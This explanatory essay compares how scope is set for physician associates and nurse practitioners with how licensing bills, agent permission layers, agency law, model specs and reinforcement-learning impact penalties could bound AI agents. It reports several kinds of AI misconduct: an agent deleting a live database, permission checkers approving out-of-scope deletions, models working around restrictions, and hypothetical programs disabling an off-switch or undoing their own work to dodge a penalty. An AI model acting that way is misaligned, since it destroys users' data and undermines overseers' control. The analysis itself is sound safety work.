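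### England's physician associates

England widened the role of physician associates before looking for evidence. They usually have a science degree and two years of further training, and they take histories, examine patients and suggest treatment under a doctor's supervision. The National Health Service began using them in the early 2000s. By 2025 it had about 3,500 and planned to have 10,000 by 2036. No national scope of practice defined their work, so employers largely decided what they did.

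Public concern grew after Emily Chesterton, a 30-year-old actor, died in 2022. A physician associate at her GP practice had seen her twice and missed a blood clot. Chesterton had thought she was seeing a doctor. The government asked Gillian Leng, a doctor and former head of the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, to review the role.

Leng's report of July 2025 found that research on safety was limited and often poor. Trisha Greenhalgh and Martin McKee had already warned in *Physician associates and anaesthetic associates in UK* (2025) that a few small studies without reported harm did not establish that the role was safe. Leng found no convincing reason either to abolish the role of physician associate or to leave it unchanged.

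Leng recommended that physician associates stop seeing patients who don't yet have a diagnosis, except under national protocols for suitable cases. She also said new associates should spend at least two years in hospitals before moving to general practice. She wanted to rename them "physician assistants" so that patients wouldn't mistake them for doctors. The government accepted all 18 of her recommendations.

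The limit on seeing undiagnosed patients is reasonable, because Chesterton died after this kind of care and Chan and Chen found that nurse practitioners did worse at it. But Leng had no trial showing that the narrower role would be safer overall, and some patients may now wait longer for a GP. With so little evidence, the decision depended mainly on who had the burden of proof. For two decades employers could expand the role unless someone proved harm, but after the review physician associates had to earn wider tasks. The health service could have avoided much of this dispute by measuring outcomes from the start.

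### Physician-led care and its critics

The AMA argues that physicians should lead care, first because they have more training. By its count, a physician completes 12,000 to 16,000 hours of clinical training, compared with 500 to 720 for a nurse practitioner. Those extra hours matter most when a common complaint has a rare and dangerous cause, and no trial so far has been well designed to count such cases. A nurse practitioner may also not know that a case is beyond her. Putting a physician in charge of the team gives her someone to ask and makes one person responsible for the patient's whole plan.

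The AMA can also cite a physician-owned clinic in Mississippi, which reported in 2022 that patients cost about $43 more a month if their main clinician was a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. That comparison wasn't randomized, but its result agrees with that of Chan and Chen's more careful one.

Critics reply that patients care about results rather than hours of training. The count of hours also leaves out the years many nurse practitioners worked as registered nurses. In primary care, the subject of most of the disputed laws, randomized trials have repeatedly failed to find the harm that the AMA predicts. Supervision is often nominal, yet patients pay more and wait longer under it.

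The evidence supports deciding task by task, since neither side's general rule fits it. The critics have the better case on primary care and on paper agreements, and the AMA does on emergency departments and other work with undiagnosed patients.

### Who would set the boundary for AI

People are now having the same argument about clinical AI. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. In a JAMA opinion piece published the same week, former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and his coauthors argued that autonomous AI will probably be better than doctors at many cognitive tasks by 2030, and that keeping a human in the loop could make care worse. Whyte chose one of the hardest cases for AI. Renewing amlodipine for a stable patient is much easier, and evidence about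 one case shouldn't decide the other.

Each side also wants to choose who decides. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) says the aim is not for physicians to keep every task they perform today, but it gives them a central role in defining which tasks they keep. An existing AMA policy, reproduced in AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), requires a "qualified human" to be involved in clinical decisions that AI influences, and defines that person as a licensed physician. A nurse practitioner in Utah may renew a blood-pressure drug on her own authority, yet under this policy she couldn't be the qualified human who checks an AI's renewal of the same drug, a restriction with no obvious safety reason.

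The same policy says physicians shouldn't be liable for an AI tool's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about it. That is fair to the physician, who can't inspect the model, but it weakens the claim that a physician in the loop makes someone accountable.

The AI industry's preferred arrangement has the opposite bias. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has posted a draft bill called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The bill closely resembles the Cicero Institute's model act. Its nine-member board would include four licensed clinicians, one member of the public and four people with expertise in fields such as AI, health technology or patient safety. The governor could dismiss any board member at will.

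A new general restriction on AI providers would need a two-thirds vote, so any four members could block it. The membership clause doesn't exclude people who work for AI companies. If four of them held seats, they would have the same kind of veto as the electricians in the FTC's example. Competition law probably wouldn't prevent this kind of capture by newcomers, because it mainly targets boards that keep rivals out, like one run by dentists, and this board would be letting them in.

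| | Who decides | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| AMA policy | A physician, for clinical decisions that AI influences | Developers have to show that the system is safe and effective |
| Utah's agreements | A state office and the licensing division | The company has to satisfy the state before each new phase |
| ALEC's draft | A state director, with a board that can block new restrictions | The company for a full licence; the state for a new general restriction |

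Under the draft, a new provider would normally spend two years on a provisional licence and would then have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human. During those two years, the state could limit the number of patients or require physicians to review cases. But the limits on patient numbers and location wouldn't apply to people with severe or multiple chronic conditions if a physician referred them and they consented. The sickest patients could therefore be among the first to use a system outside its testing limits.

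To restrict AI providers generally, the state would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients and would have to choose the least restrictive remedy. This standard is sensible for a profession with a long record, but applying it to a new system would create the reverse of the problem Leng faced, because a lack of evidence would favour the newcomer.

### What physicians and AI companies stand to gain

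A rule that a physician must approve each AI decision benefits physicians, who are paid for the approvals, but it also limits how cheap the service can become. AI companies benefit from rules that let them bill as providers without paying for physician approval.

Cicero's bill would give them more than that. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an article on a physician's blog, points out that the bill caps damages for pain and suffering while a company is in the state's test programme. The bill also shields the company's medical director from automatic liability for what the AI does and prevents other licensing boards from restricting reliance on the service. Under the bill, oversight should not protect "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions", but the article fairly observes that these clauses protect the economic interests of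 AI companies.

Some of the ALEC draft's safeguards are stronger than anything in Utah's agreement with Doctronic. Companies would have to act in the patient's interest, keep advertisements out of consultations, and store a copy of every version of their system for two years. The stored copies would help an investigator find out what went wrong, but the rule exempts parts that the company can't access, such as another firm's language model, which may well be the source of the mistake.

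The draft also requires a state to accept a company that another state has licensed, unless the licensing state's rules are materially less protective or another exception applies. This saves companies from repeating the same tests 50 times. But it also rewards them for applying first wherever approval is easiest, and leaves other states to argue that the licensing state's rules are too lax.

Companies that win a licence will become incumbents themselves. They may then raise safety objections to keep out a cheaper applicant, much as North Carolina's dentists did with their competitors. High insurance requirements, for example, protect patients but are much easier for a large company to meet.

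### The lobbying of 2026

Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, according to a Manatt Health count cited in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). By the end of July, 22 states had enacted 33 of them. Most bills fail, so a group that only wants to stop a change has an advantage.

Cicero, founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has faced that disadvantage. Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced versions of its act in 2026, but neither passed. Cicero published a revised version in September, and Nonalgorithmic reports that lobbyists are organizing campaigns across several states for the 2027 sessions. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a federal bill that would also let AI prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA approves it.

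The AMA's position hardened over the year. In March a member proposed that it draft model laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe. In June, the AMA announced, its delegates adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and not decide autonomously. The October framework was more flexible and allowed for a system to earn authority for a defined clinical function, though the AMA added that this wouldn't be a licence to practise medicine. In November, AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answered "Not AI" in its headline.

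The October framework is the most promising of these proposals because it allows a separate decision about each task, an approach supported by research on nurses. It would work better if physicians didn't control the decision. A state could give the votes to people who earn nothing from medicine or AI, and have physicians and engineers advise them in public. Utah's dispute with its medical board showed the risk of consulting advisers too late. The voting members could then match the burden of proof to the task, requiring much less evidence to let an AI renew a prescription for allergy pills than to let it decide whether chest pain is a heart attack.

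## Turning a scope into limits on a software agent

Once a state has decided what an AI system may do, someone has to keep the software within those limits. Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to handle refill requests. The agent may renew drugs on a formulary for the clinic's own patients, at the dose on the current prescription. It may not start a drug, change a dose or delete a request, and it must escalate every other case to a clinician. A pharmacist could read and follow these terms, but the clinic's engineers have to build them into the agent.

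They can do so in five layers. Some make an out-of-scope action impossible, and others only make it less likely.

| Layer | In the refill agent | Who enforces it | Does it need the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and logins the agent never gets | No function for deleting requests | Whoever sets up the agent | No |
| Allow-lists | Renewals only for drugs on the formulary | An ordinary program between the model and its tools | No |
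| Delegated credentials | A signed permission that covers renewals only | The pharmacy or other service that receives the request | No, but it needs the service's |
| A separate checker | A second model reviews each proposed action | The checker and the program that carries out its verdict | No, but the checker can misjudge |
| Instructions | "Do not change doses" | The model itself | Yes, entirely |

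### Tools and logins

A language model produces only text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as sending a message or editing a record. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. If the harness has no function for deleting a refill request, the agent can't delete one, whatever the model writes. The clinic can also give the agent an account that can read laboratory results but not edit them. An auditor can check these limits by reading a list of functions and accounts.

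Most tools do more than one thing, so a tool an agent needs for its work may also let it act outside its scope. A function that edits prescriptions could renew amlodipine, but it could also change the dose from 10 milligrams to 5. Engineers would do better to write a narrower function that accepts only a prescription number and copies everything else from the old prescription, so that the model has no way to enter a new dose.

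Narrow functions take work to write, and many agents get broad ones instead. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe their company's library of 163 "skills", instruction files that an agent loads when a research task calls for them. Of the 100 files that list the tools they need, 94 include a command shell, with which an agent can run almost any program its account allows. These lists also restrict nothing unless the software that runs the agent enforces them.

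### Lists of permitted files, sites and drugs

An allow-list permits only the items on it. Before a renewal leaves the clinic, a simple program can check the drug against the formulary and reject the renewal if the drug isn't listed.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) explains why such rules are attractive. If a coding agent may read only the files in a project folder, a program can check each request instantly and give the same answer every time. A second model deciding whether a file outside the folder is relevant to the task would have to guess what the user had in mind.

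Their survey covered 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders or networks, 15 asked users to approve individual actions, and 14 let users write policies for the agent. The count of products with boundary settings doesn't measure how tightly users set them.

The boundaries also tend to widen. A user who tires of approval requests clicks "always allow", and the permission remains after the need for it has passed. Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to narrow a boundary once it has widened. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which they attribute to a configuration that let the agent change live systems during development work. Permissions that expire at the end of a task would reduce this risk, for the same reason that Utah's agreements lapse after a fixed term.

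Products also start from opposite defaults. The coding tool Aider runs without a sandbox, while OpenAI's Codex starts in a container with no network access. Codex's default, like a practice act's, is no access without permission. This is safer but hinders any task that needs the network.

A list can't express every part of a scope. "Drugs on the formulary" is easy to check, but "cases that a clinician should see" is not, so the clinic needs another way to catch those cases.

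### Permissions that other services can check

The pharmacy that receives the agent's renewals can't see the clinic's internal limits. If the agent logs in with a physician's password, the pharmacy's system treats every request as the physician's own.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of what can go wrong. A physician uses an agent to suggest diagnoses in a telemedicine portal. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a physician can, and gives it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it suggests a diagnosis without using the video. It adds a standard warning that it did not use all the available information, but the physician overlooks the warning.

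Their remedy is a delegated credential. The user digitally signs a permission that identifies the agent, the person it acts for and what it may do. The portal checks the signature and refuses anything the credential doesn't cover. The credential can also describe the agent's abilities, so the portal could have flagged the video for a human to watch. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that already let a calendar app read someone's calendar without learning their password.

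A traveller who wants an agent to book a flight could type her card number into the conversation and ask the agent to stay within budget, but then the limit holds only as long as the model follows the instruction. If she gives the agent a delegated credential instead, the booking service stores the card and enforces the spending limit itself.

The refill agent's credential would cover only renewals. The pharmacy's software would then reject a changed dose even if every check inside the clinic had failed. This outside check is valuable because, like a human pharmacist's, it is independent of the company that built the agent.

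The drawback is that the other service must recognize the credential and be able to tell a renewal from a new prescription. Reid and colleagues, in a report for the Australian government, point out that an organization has less control when its agents deal with outsiders. A clinic can govern every agent it runs and agree on rules with its partner pharmacies, but on the open internet no single authority can require every website to check what an agent may do.

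### A second model that reviews each action

None of these layers can determine whether an action of a permitted kind is what the user wanted in this case. Many products leave that decision to the user, who may have to approve dozens of steps in one coding task. Wang and colleagues warn that people become "OK-button machines", and compare them with internet users who click through more than 90% of browser security warnings.

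Several coding agents offer an automatic mode, in which a second model checks whether each proposed action fits the user's request. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar check for dots, the company's always-on personal agents. It also describes a separate computer for each agent and rules that the user sets.

These products weaken one of Wang and colleagues' arguments. In April the researchers found no product that automatically tested actions against the user's request, and they took this as evidence that companies need human judgment. By November at least three widely used coding agents had a feature very close to this kind of testing, though the first results were poor.

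Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each agent performed 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each task had an answer key that defined which objects the agent could change. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The key allows the agent to delete only the user's own. The agent proposes deleting someone else's files, and the checker approves.

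The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions in all. Their checkers approved 54% to 93% of these and blocked 10% to 37% of the authorized actions. The checkers did not block out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

This is less damning than it sounds, because for 132 of the 143 actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything its tools had returned. The benchmark is designed to leave the scope ambiguous, so the checkers were mostly enforcing rules that nobody had given them.

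### Adding a scope statement

Yang and colleagues then added a short scope statement to each request that limited the agent to a named environment, owner and, usually, software component. For the experiment files, the statement allowed the agent to delete only files that were in the development environment, owned by "alex" and part of the "auth" component. The researchers gave the checkers the same recorded actions, without carrying them out.

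| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Wrong approvals and wrong blocks both fell, although the drop in Codex's wrong blocks could be due to chance. Making a checker stricter would normally reduce wrong approvals but increase wrong blocks. The researchers also ran all 143 out-of-scope actions and a sample of 84 authorized ones through the same procedure with nine models. In that test, wrong approvals fell from 58% to 9%, and wrong blocks from 25% to 9%.

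Stronger models did not help in the same way. With the original requests, a stronger checker made Codex and Qwen Code slightly worse. Claude Code's wrong approvals fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the detailed stage of review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. As a result, the number of authorized actions it blocked in a separate test rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

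Giving the checker more information helped only once the rule was explicit. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that receives only the command can't determine who owns the job. Even with a scope statement, the models in the common procedure approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations. When they also received the agent's tool outputs, the approval rate fell to 4%.

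Codex's checker wrongly approved some out-of-scope actions that it had rated as poorly authorized. The checker rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with scope statements, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually with a note that the action was small or reversible.

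This turns a rule about acts into a judgment about outcomes. Deleting a colleague's file is out of scope even if a backup exists, much as the Alberta pharmacist's label was out of scope even though it was accurate. A developer who wants a real boundary should block any action that lacks authorization and use the risk rating only for authorized actions.

The checkers were also inconsistent. Claude Code's default checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and approved 13, then 10, then 16. A program that compares a drug with a formulary doesn't vary like this, which is a good reason to use a list wherever the scope can be written as one.

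The agents improved even more than their checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with scope statements, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks whose outcome matched the answer key rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept attempting an unrelated action that its system denied.

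However, the researchers wrote the statements from the answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. Real users will forget conditions or get them wrong, and the study didn't test what happens then. All the requests were benign, and eight statements covered every maintenance task. A clinic's scope would be harder to write, because a rule like "escalate anything unusual" can't be expressed as an owner and a folder. The results are strong evidence that agents and checkers do better when someone states the scope, but they don't show how well people will state it.

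### Ambiguous instructions in agency law

Lawyers have long dealt with incomplete instructions. Agency law governs agents, who act for someone else, called the principal. For example, an employee who signs contracts for a company is its agent.

An agent's actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do and what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, illustrate the second part with a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably has implied authority to choose FedEx, because the boss stressed urgency and set no price limit, but chartering a plane would be much harder to defend.

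The same test helps with the experiment files. A new employee asked to clear out old files would probably think she had to check before deleting a colleague's. She would be less likely to guess that her boss meant only one software component. A reasonable reading can therefore supply some, but not all, of the missing rules in Yang and colleagues' tasks.

The agent can ask about the rest. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which website the agent may use, what it may sell or how it may advertise. Kolt notes that human agents must interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes have a duty to seek clarification. But a user who has to answer 20 questions might as well do the work herself. It makes sense for an agent to ask when a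 mistake would be hard to undo and to use its judgment on lower-stakes choices, such as which courier to use.

Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. If the clinic tells a pharmacy that its agent handles its prescriptions, the pharmacy could reasonably rely on a dose the agent changed. The clinic would then have trouble escaping responsibility by pointing to an instruction that the pharmacy never saw. This is another reason to use delegated credentials, since a pharmacy that has received a renewals-only permission can't reasonably believe that the agent may change doses.

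A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, in a case that Desai and Riedl cite. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare, and the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misstatement. The case therefore isn't a precedent on apparent authority, but the passenger had just as little reason to suspect that the chatbot was wrong.

Agency law relies heavily on penalties. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to pay for the deal herself or lose her fee, but such threats deter software no better than licensing sanctions do. Desai and Riedl therefore treat the law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They are fairly optimistic because an agent can't buy anything unless the seller's system accepts the order. Kolt doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret, and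 wants new technical and legal infrastructure.

Desai and Riedl's argument is stronger for purchases, where the seller and the card company both have reasons to check. Kolt's concern is more persuasive for actions inside the user's own systems. No seller checks what a coding agent does to a colleague's files, so the user has to.

### Limits in instruction files

Many products let users write instructions in ordinary language, in a file that the agent reads before it starts work. These instructions limit the agent only if it follows them. One added statement kept three agents in scope across 384 runs, so Wang and colleagues' view that this approach is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave" is too harsh for ordinary work. It is a fair warning for a clinic, where the agent reads text from many sources and a single wrong dose could injure someone.

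An instruction also has to be in a file that the agent loads. Kassis and colleagues searched the 163 skill files in their library for explicit limits on scope and confirmed them in only ten. Ten is a lower bound, because the search could have missed unusual wording. The 163 files also include many that hardly need a limit, such as instructions for drawing charts. Limits were more common in the riskier categories. Five of the nine clinical and regulatory skills had a confirmed limit, as did two of the six for medical imaging, neuroscience and pathology.

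The library's general description restricts imaging and pathology work to research, but an agent that uses a single skill loads only that skill's file, so it may never see the restriction. The clinical reporting skill takes a better approach by including the limits in its own file, which marks the output as a draft that isn't for clinical use and tells the agent to stop if no qualified reviewer is available. Any developer who writes a scope in a policy document should check that the relevant part reaches the model along with the task.

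### How developers write the duty to stay in scope

AI companies also train their models to respect limits in general, so that users don't have to repeat them. Three developers have published how they want their models to behave, and each leaves the model a different amount of discretion.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the Spec's chain of command: OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. This is much like a medical scope, in which a statute sets the limits and a collaboration agreement fills in the details. In a new section, OpenAI asks models to remain correctable and not to evade monitoring or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs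 Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

Within those boundaries, OpenAI relies heavily on its models' judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions so that they can handle situations their instructions don't address. But the company doesn't want a model to overrule its instructions for the good of society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. California's pharmacists are in a similar position when they think a different dose would be better.

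Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should act and why, compares Claude to a conscientious professional who stays within what she has been asked and authorized to do and raises objections openly. If Claude can't complete a task as specified, Anthropic would much rather it report this than get around a safeguard.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is the most explicit about priorities. As THE Journal reported, it ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail the task if the only alternative is to work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is evidence of what the company intends, not of how its models behave.

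Microsoft's rule is the easiest to test because an auditor can give the refill agent a request that it can't complete within its permission and see whether it stops. Testing for good judgment is harder because experts may disagree about the right answer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and therefore don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Judgment is still necessary, since no rule can list every way an instruction might be incomplete.

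None of these documents guarantees how a model will behave. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had at times worked around restrictions instead of stopping. A clinic should therefore enforce a limit such as "never change a dose" through the agent's tools, and rely on training mainly for cases that no list can describe.

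A duty to fail can also harm the person who needed the task done. If the refill agent stops when a patient requests insulin because the drug isn't on the formulary, she may run out before a clinician sees the case. The agent can still help her while staying in scope. In Utah, it could escalate the request and suggest that she ask a pharmacist for an interim refill.

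## Computing an impact penalty inside the system

Every limit on the refill agent so far depends on someone writing down what it may do. An impact penalty is meant to discourage effects that no written rule covers. Researchers have mostly studied it in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to choose the ones that bring higher rewards.

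Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step the program receives:

*r* − *λ* × *d*(*s*; *b*)

Here *r* is the ordinary reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the program acts, and *b* is the baseline state to compare it with. The deviation measure *d* turns the difference between *s* and *b* into a number. The weight *λ* determines how much reward each unit of deviation costs. (Some papers write *β* or *μ* for the weight.)

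A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so a kitchen robot with a suitably weighted penalty would still break eggs to make an omelette, but it wouldn't break a vase to save a few steps.

### A shortcut through a vase

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1.0 for crossing a room by the shortest path, which breaks a vase, and 0.9 for walking round the vase. The designers measure deviation by the change in the robot's attainable utility, which is how well it could still achieve various other goals. Breaking the vase changes attainable utility by 0.6, and walking round it by 0.05.

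| | Reward | Shift | Total if *λ* = 0.1 | Total if *λ* = 0.5 | Total if *λ* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 1.0 | 0.6 | **0.94** | 0.70 | −11.0 |
| Walk round | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.895 | **0.875** | −0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The robot breaks the vase if 1.0 − 0.6*λ* is more than 0.9 − 0.05*λ*, which is true when *λ* is below 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. When *λ* is above 18, the penalty for walking round is larger than the reward, so the robot does best by standing still. Any weight between 0.18 and 18 makes the robot walk round the vase, which leaves a wide range to choose from.

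That range exists only because the measure separates the two paths so well. Suppose a cruder measure also counted every footprint on the carpet and gave walking round a shift of 0.55. The robot would then never walk round, because it would break the vase at any weight below about 1.67 and do nothing at any weight above that.

### Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact AI

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Armstrong and Levinstein considered much more powerful systems. They worried that a very capable AI told to filter spam might do so by shutting down the internet. They proposed that it maximize *u* − *μR*, where *u* is its score for the task, *R* is the penalty for impact and *μ* is the penalty's weight. They also capped *u*, so that success at the task can't offset unlimited impact.

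Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To measure *R*, the designers choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI then estimates how likely each combination of values is if it is on and if it is off. One version of the penalty is the largest gap between the two:

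*R* = max over *w* of | P(*V*<sub>*w*</sub> given *X*) − P(*V*<sub>*w*</sub> given not-*X*) |

*V*<sub>*w*</sub> is the combination of values in a possible world *w*, P is a probability, and *X* is the event that the AI was turned on.

Comparing probabilities avoids penalizing the AI for pure chance. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter, who then decides a very close election. The breakfast may have changed the result, but nobody could have predicted in which direction. The probabilities barely move, so the breakfast counts as low impact.

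The formula could miss a big change, though. With billions of variables, almost any exact combination is extremely unlikely whether the AI is on or off, so even the largest gap could be tiny. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss several alternative measures but present no experiments on them.

A useful AI must also have some effect. If it answers a question, people may act on the answer, and the penalty would count everything that follows. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the content of the AI's message out of the penalty. This allows useful advice but, as they acknowledge, does not protect against dangerous advice.

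### What to compare the world with

Later researchers tested baselines in small simulated worlds. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it penalizes a program for changes that other people cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the program only has to reach a goal square. With this baseline, the program takes the sushi off the belt first, because the person would otherwise eat it and the world would no longer match its starting state. A refill agent might similarly block a physician's change to a dose.

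An inaction baseline avoids this. It is the state that would have resulted if the program had done nothing from the beginning. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the program is not penalized for letting it happen.

However, the inaction baseline can make a program undo its own work. In another world, a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the program earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the program had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The program rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty. A refill agent could do the same by renewing a prescription, collecting its reward and then cancelling the renewal.

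*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses this problem with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the program does not reduce its penalty by putting it back.

A comparison at a single moment can miss delayed effects. If a program puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks a few steps later, and by then the breakage is part of the baseline. Designers can catch this by simulating both branches into the future, assuming the program does nothing more in either.

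An impact penalty computed by simulation causes trouble when a program ought to clean up after itself but the simulation assumes that it won't. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation assumes that nobody closes the door, so the robot is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove that penalty.

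The example comes from Krakovna's later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which proposes a different solution. The designers return to a baseline that permits undoing and keep giving the task reward as long as the task stays done. The program can then close the door to reduce its penalty, but it would lose reward by putting the rescued vase back.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections. The continuing reward might outweigh new side effects, many tasks have no clear finished state, and a program that still earns reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. The last seems the most serious for a capable system, because its designers may need to switch it off to correct a mistake.

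Doing nothing isn't always safe. A car on a winding road crashes if its software does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that an inaction baseline therefore wouldn't penalize the software for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Likewise, patients run out of their drugs if the refill agent does nothing, so the baseline wouldn't penalize it for losing a request.

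### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The designers also need a way to measure deviation from the baseline. They could check whether the program can still return to it, but then the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred, since either makes the baseline unreachable.

Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability instead counts how many possible states the program has put out of reach:

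*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*N*) × the sum over all states *x* of max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*N* is the number of possible states. *R*(*b*; *x*) is how easily the program could reach state *x* from the baseline, from 0 for never to 1 for certainly, and *R*(*s*; *x*) is the same measure from the current state. This *R* is unrelated to Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. If a world has 100 states, all fully reachable from the baseline, and breaking a vase makes 40 of them unreachable, the deviation is 0.4. Breaking a second vase would make more states unreachable and increase the penalty.

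The measure treats all states as equally valuable, although people care much more about some than others. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation, or AUP, uses goals instead of states. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are ways of scoring the program on goals other than its task. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = the sum over *i* of | *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅) |

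*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the program could earn on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and pursued that goal as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The program's reward is then:

*R*<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward. Scale(*s*) is usually the sum of all the *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals.

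In the vase example, suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the robot could earn 4 on one and 6 on the other if it did nothing. If breaking the vase reduces these to 1 and 3, the penalty is 3 + 3 = 6. The scale is 10, so the shift is 0.6. If walking round the vase instead reduces them to 3.8 and 5.7, the shift is 0.05.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that goals that seem unrelated often depend on the same things. For example, damaging a factory machine makes it harder to produce any kind of widget, including the kind the designers turn out to want. A program that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals is therefore likely to stay able to pursue the right one.

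AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If a program facing shutdown disabled its off-switch, it could achieve more on almost every goal than if it had done nothing, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize it. However, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a penalty on gains can also discourage changes that people want.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* turns the penalty into a bonus for keeping options open. *Be Considerate* (2021) restates the simplest version, in which the extra reward for reaching a state *s* that doesn't end the task is:

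*β*(1 − *γ*) × the sum over *i* of *F*(*i*) × *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*)

*F*(*i*) is the probability that someone will later want task *i*, and *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) is how well the program could do that task starting from *s*. The weight *β* determines how much future tasks matter, and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. In the experiments, every possible state was an equally likely future goal. A designer who knows what people will probably ask for next could choose better probabilities.

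### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

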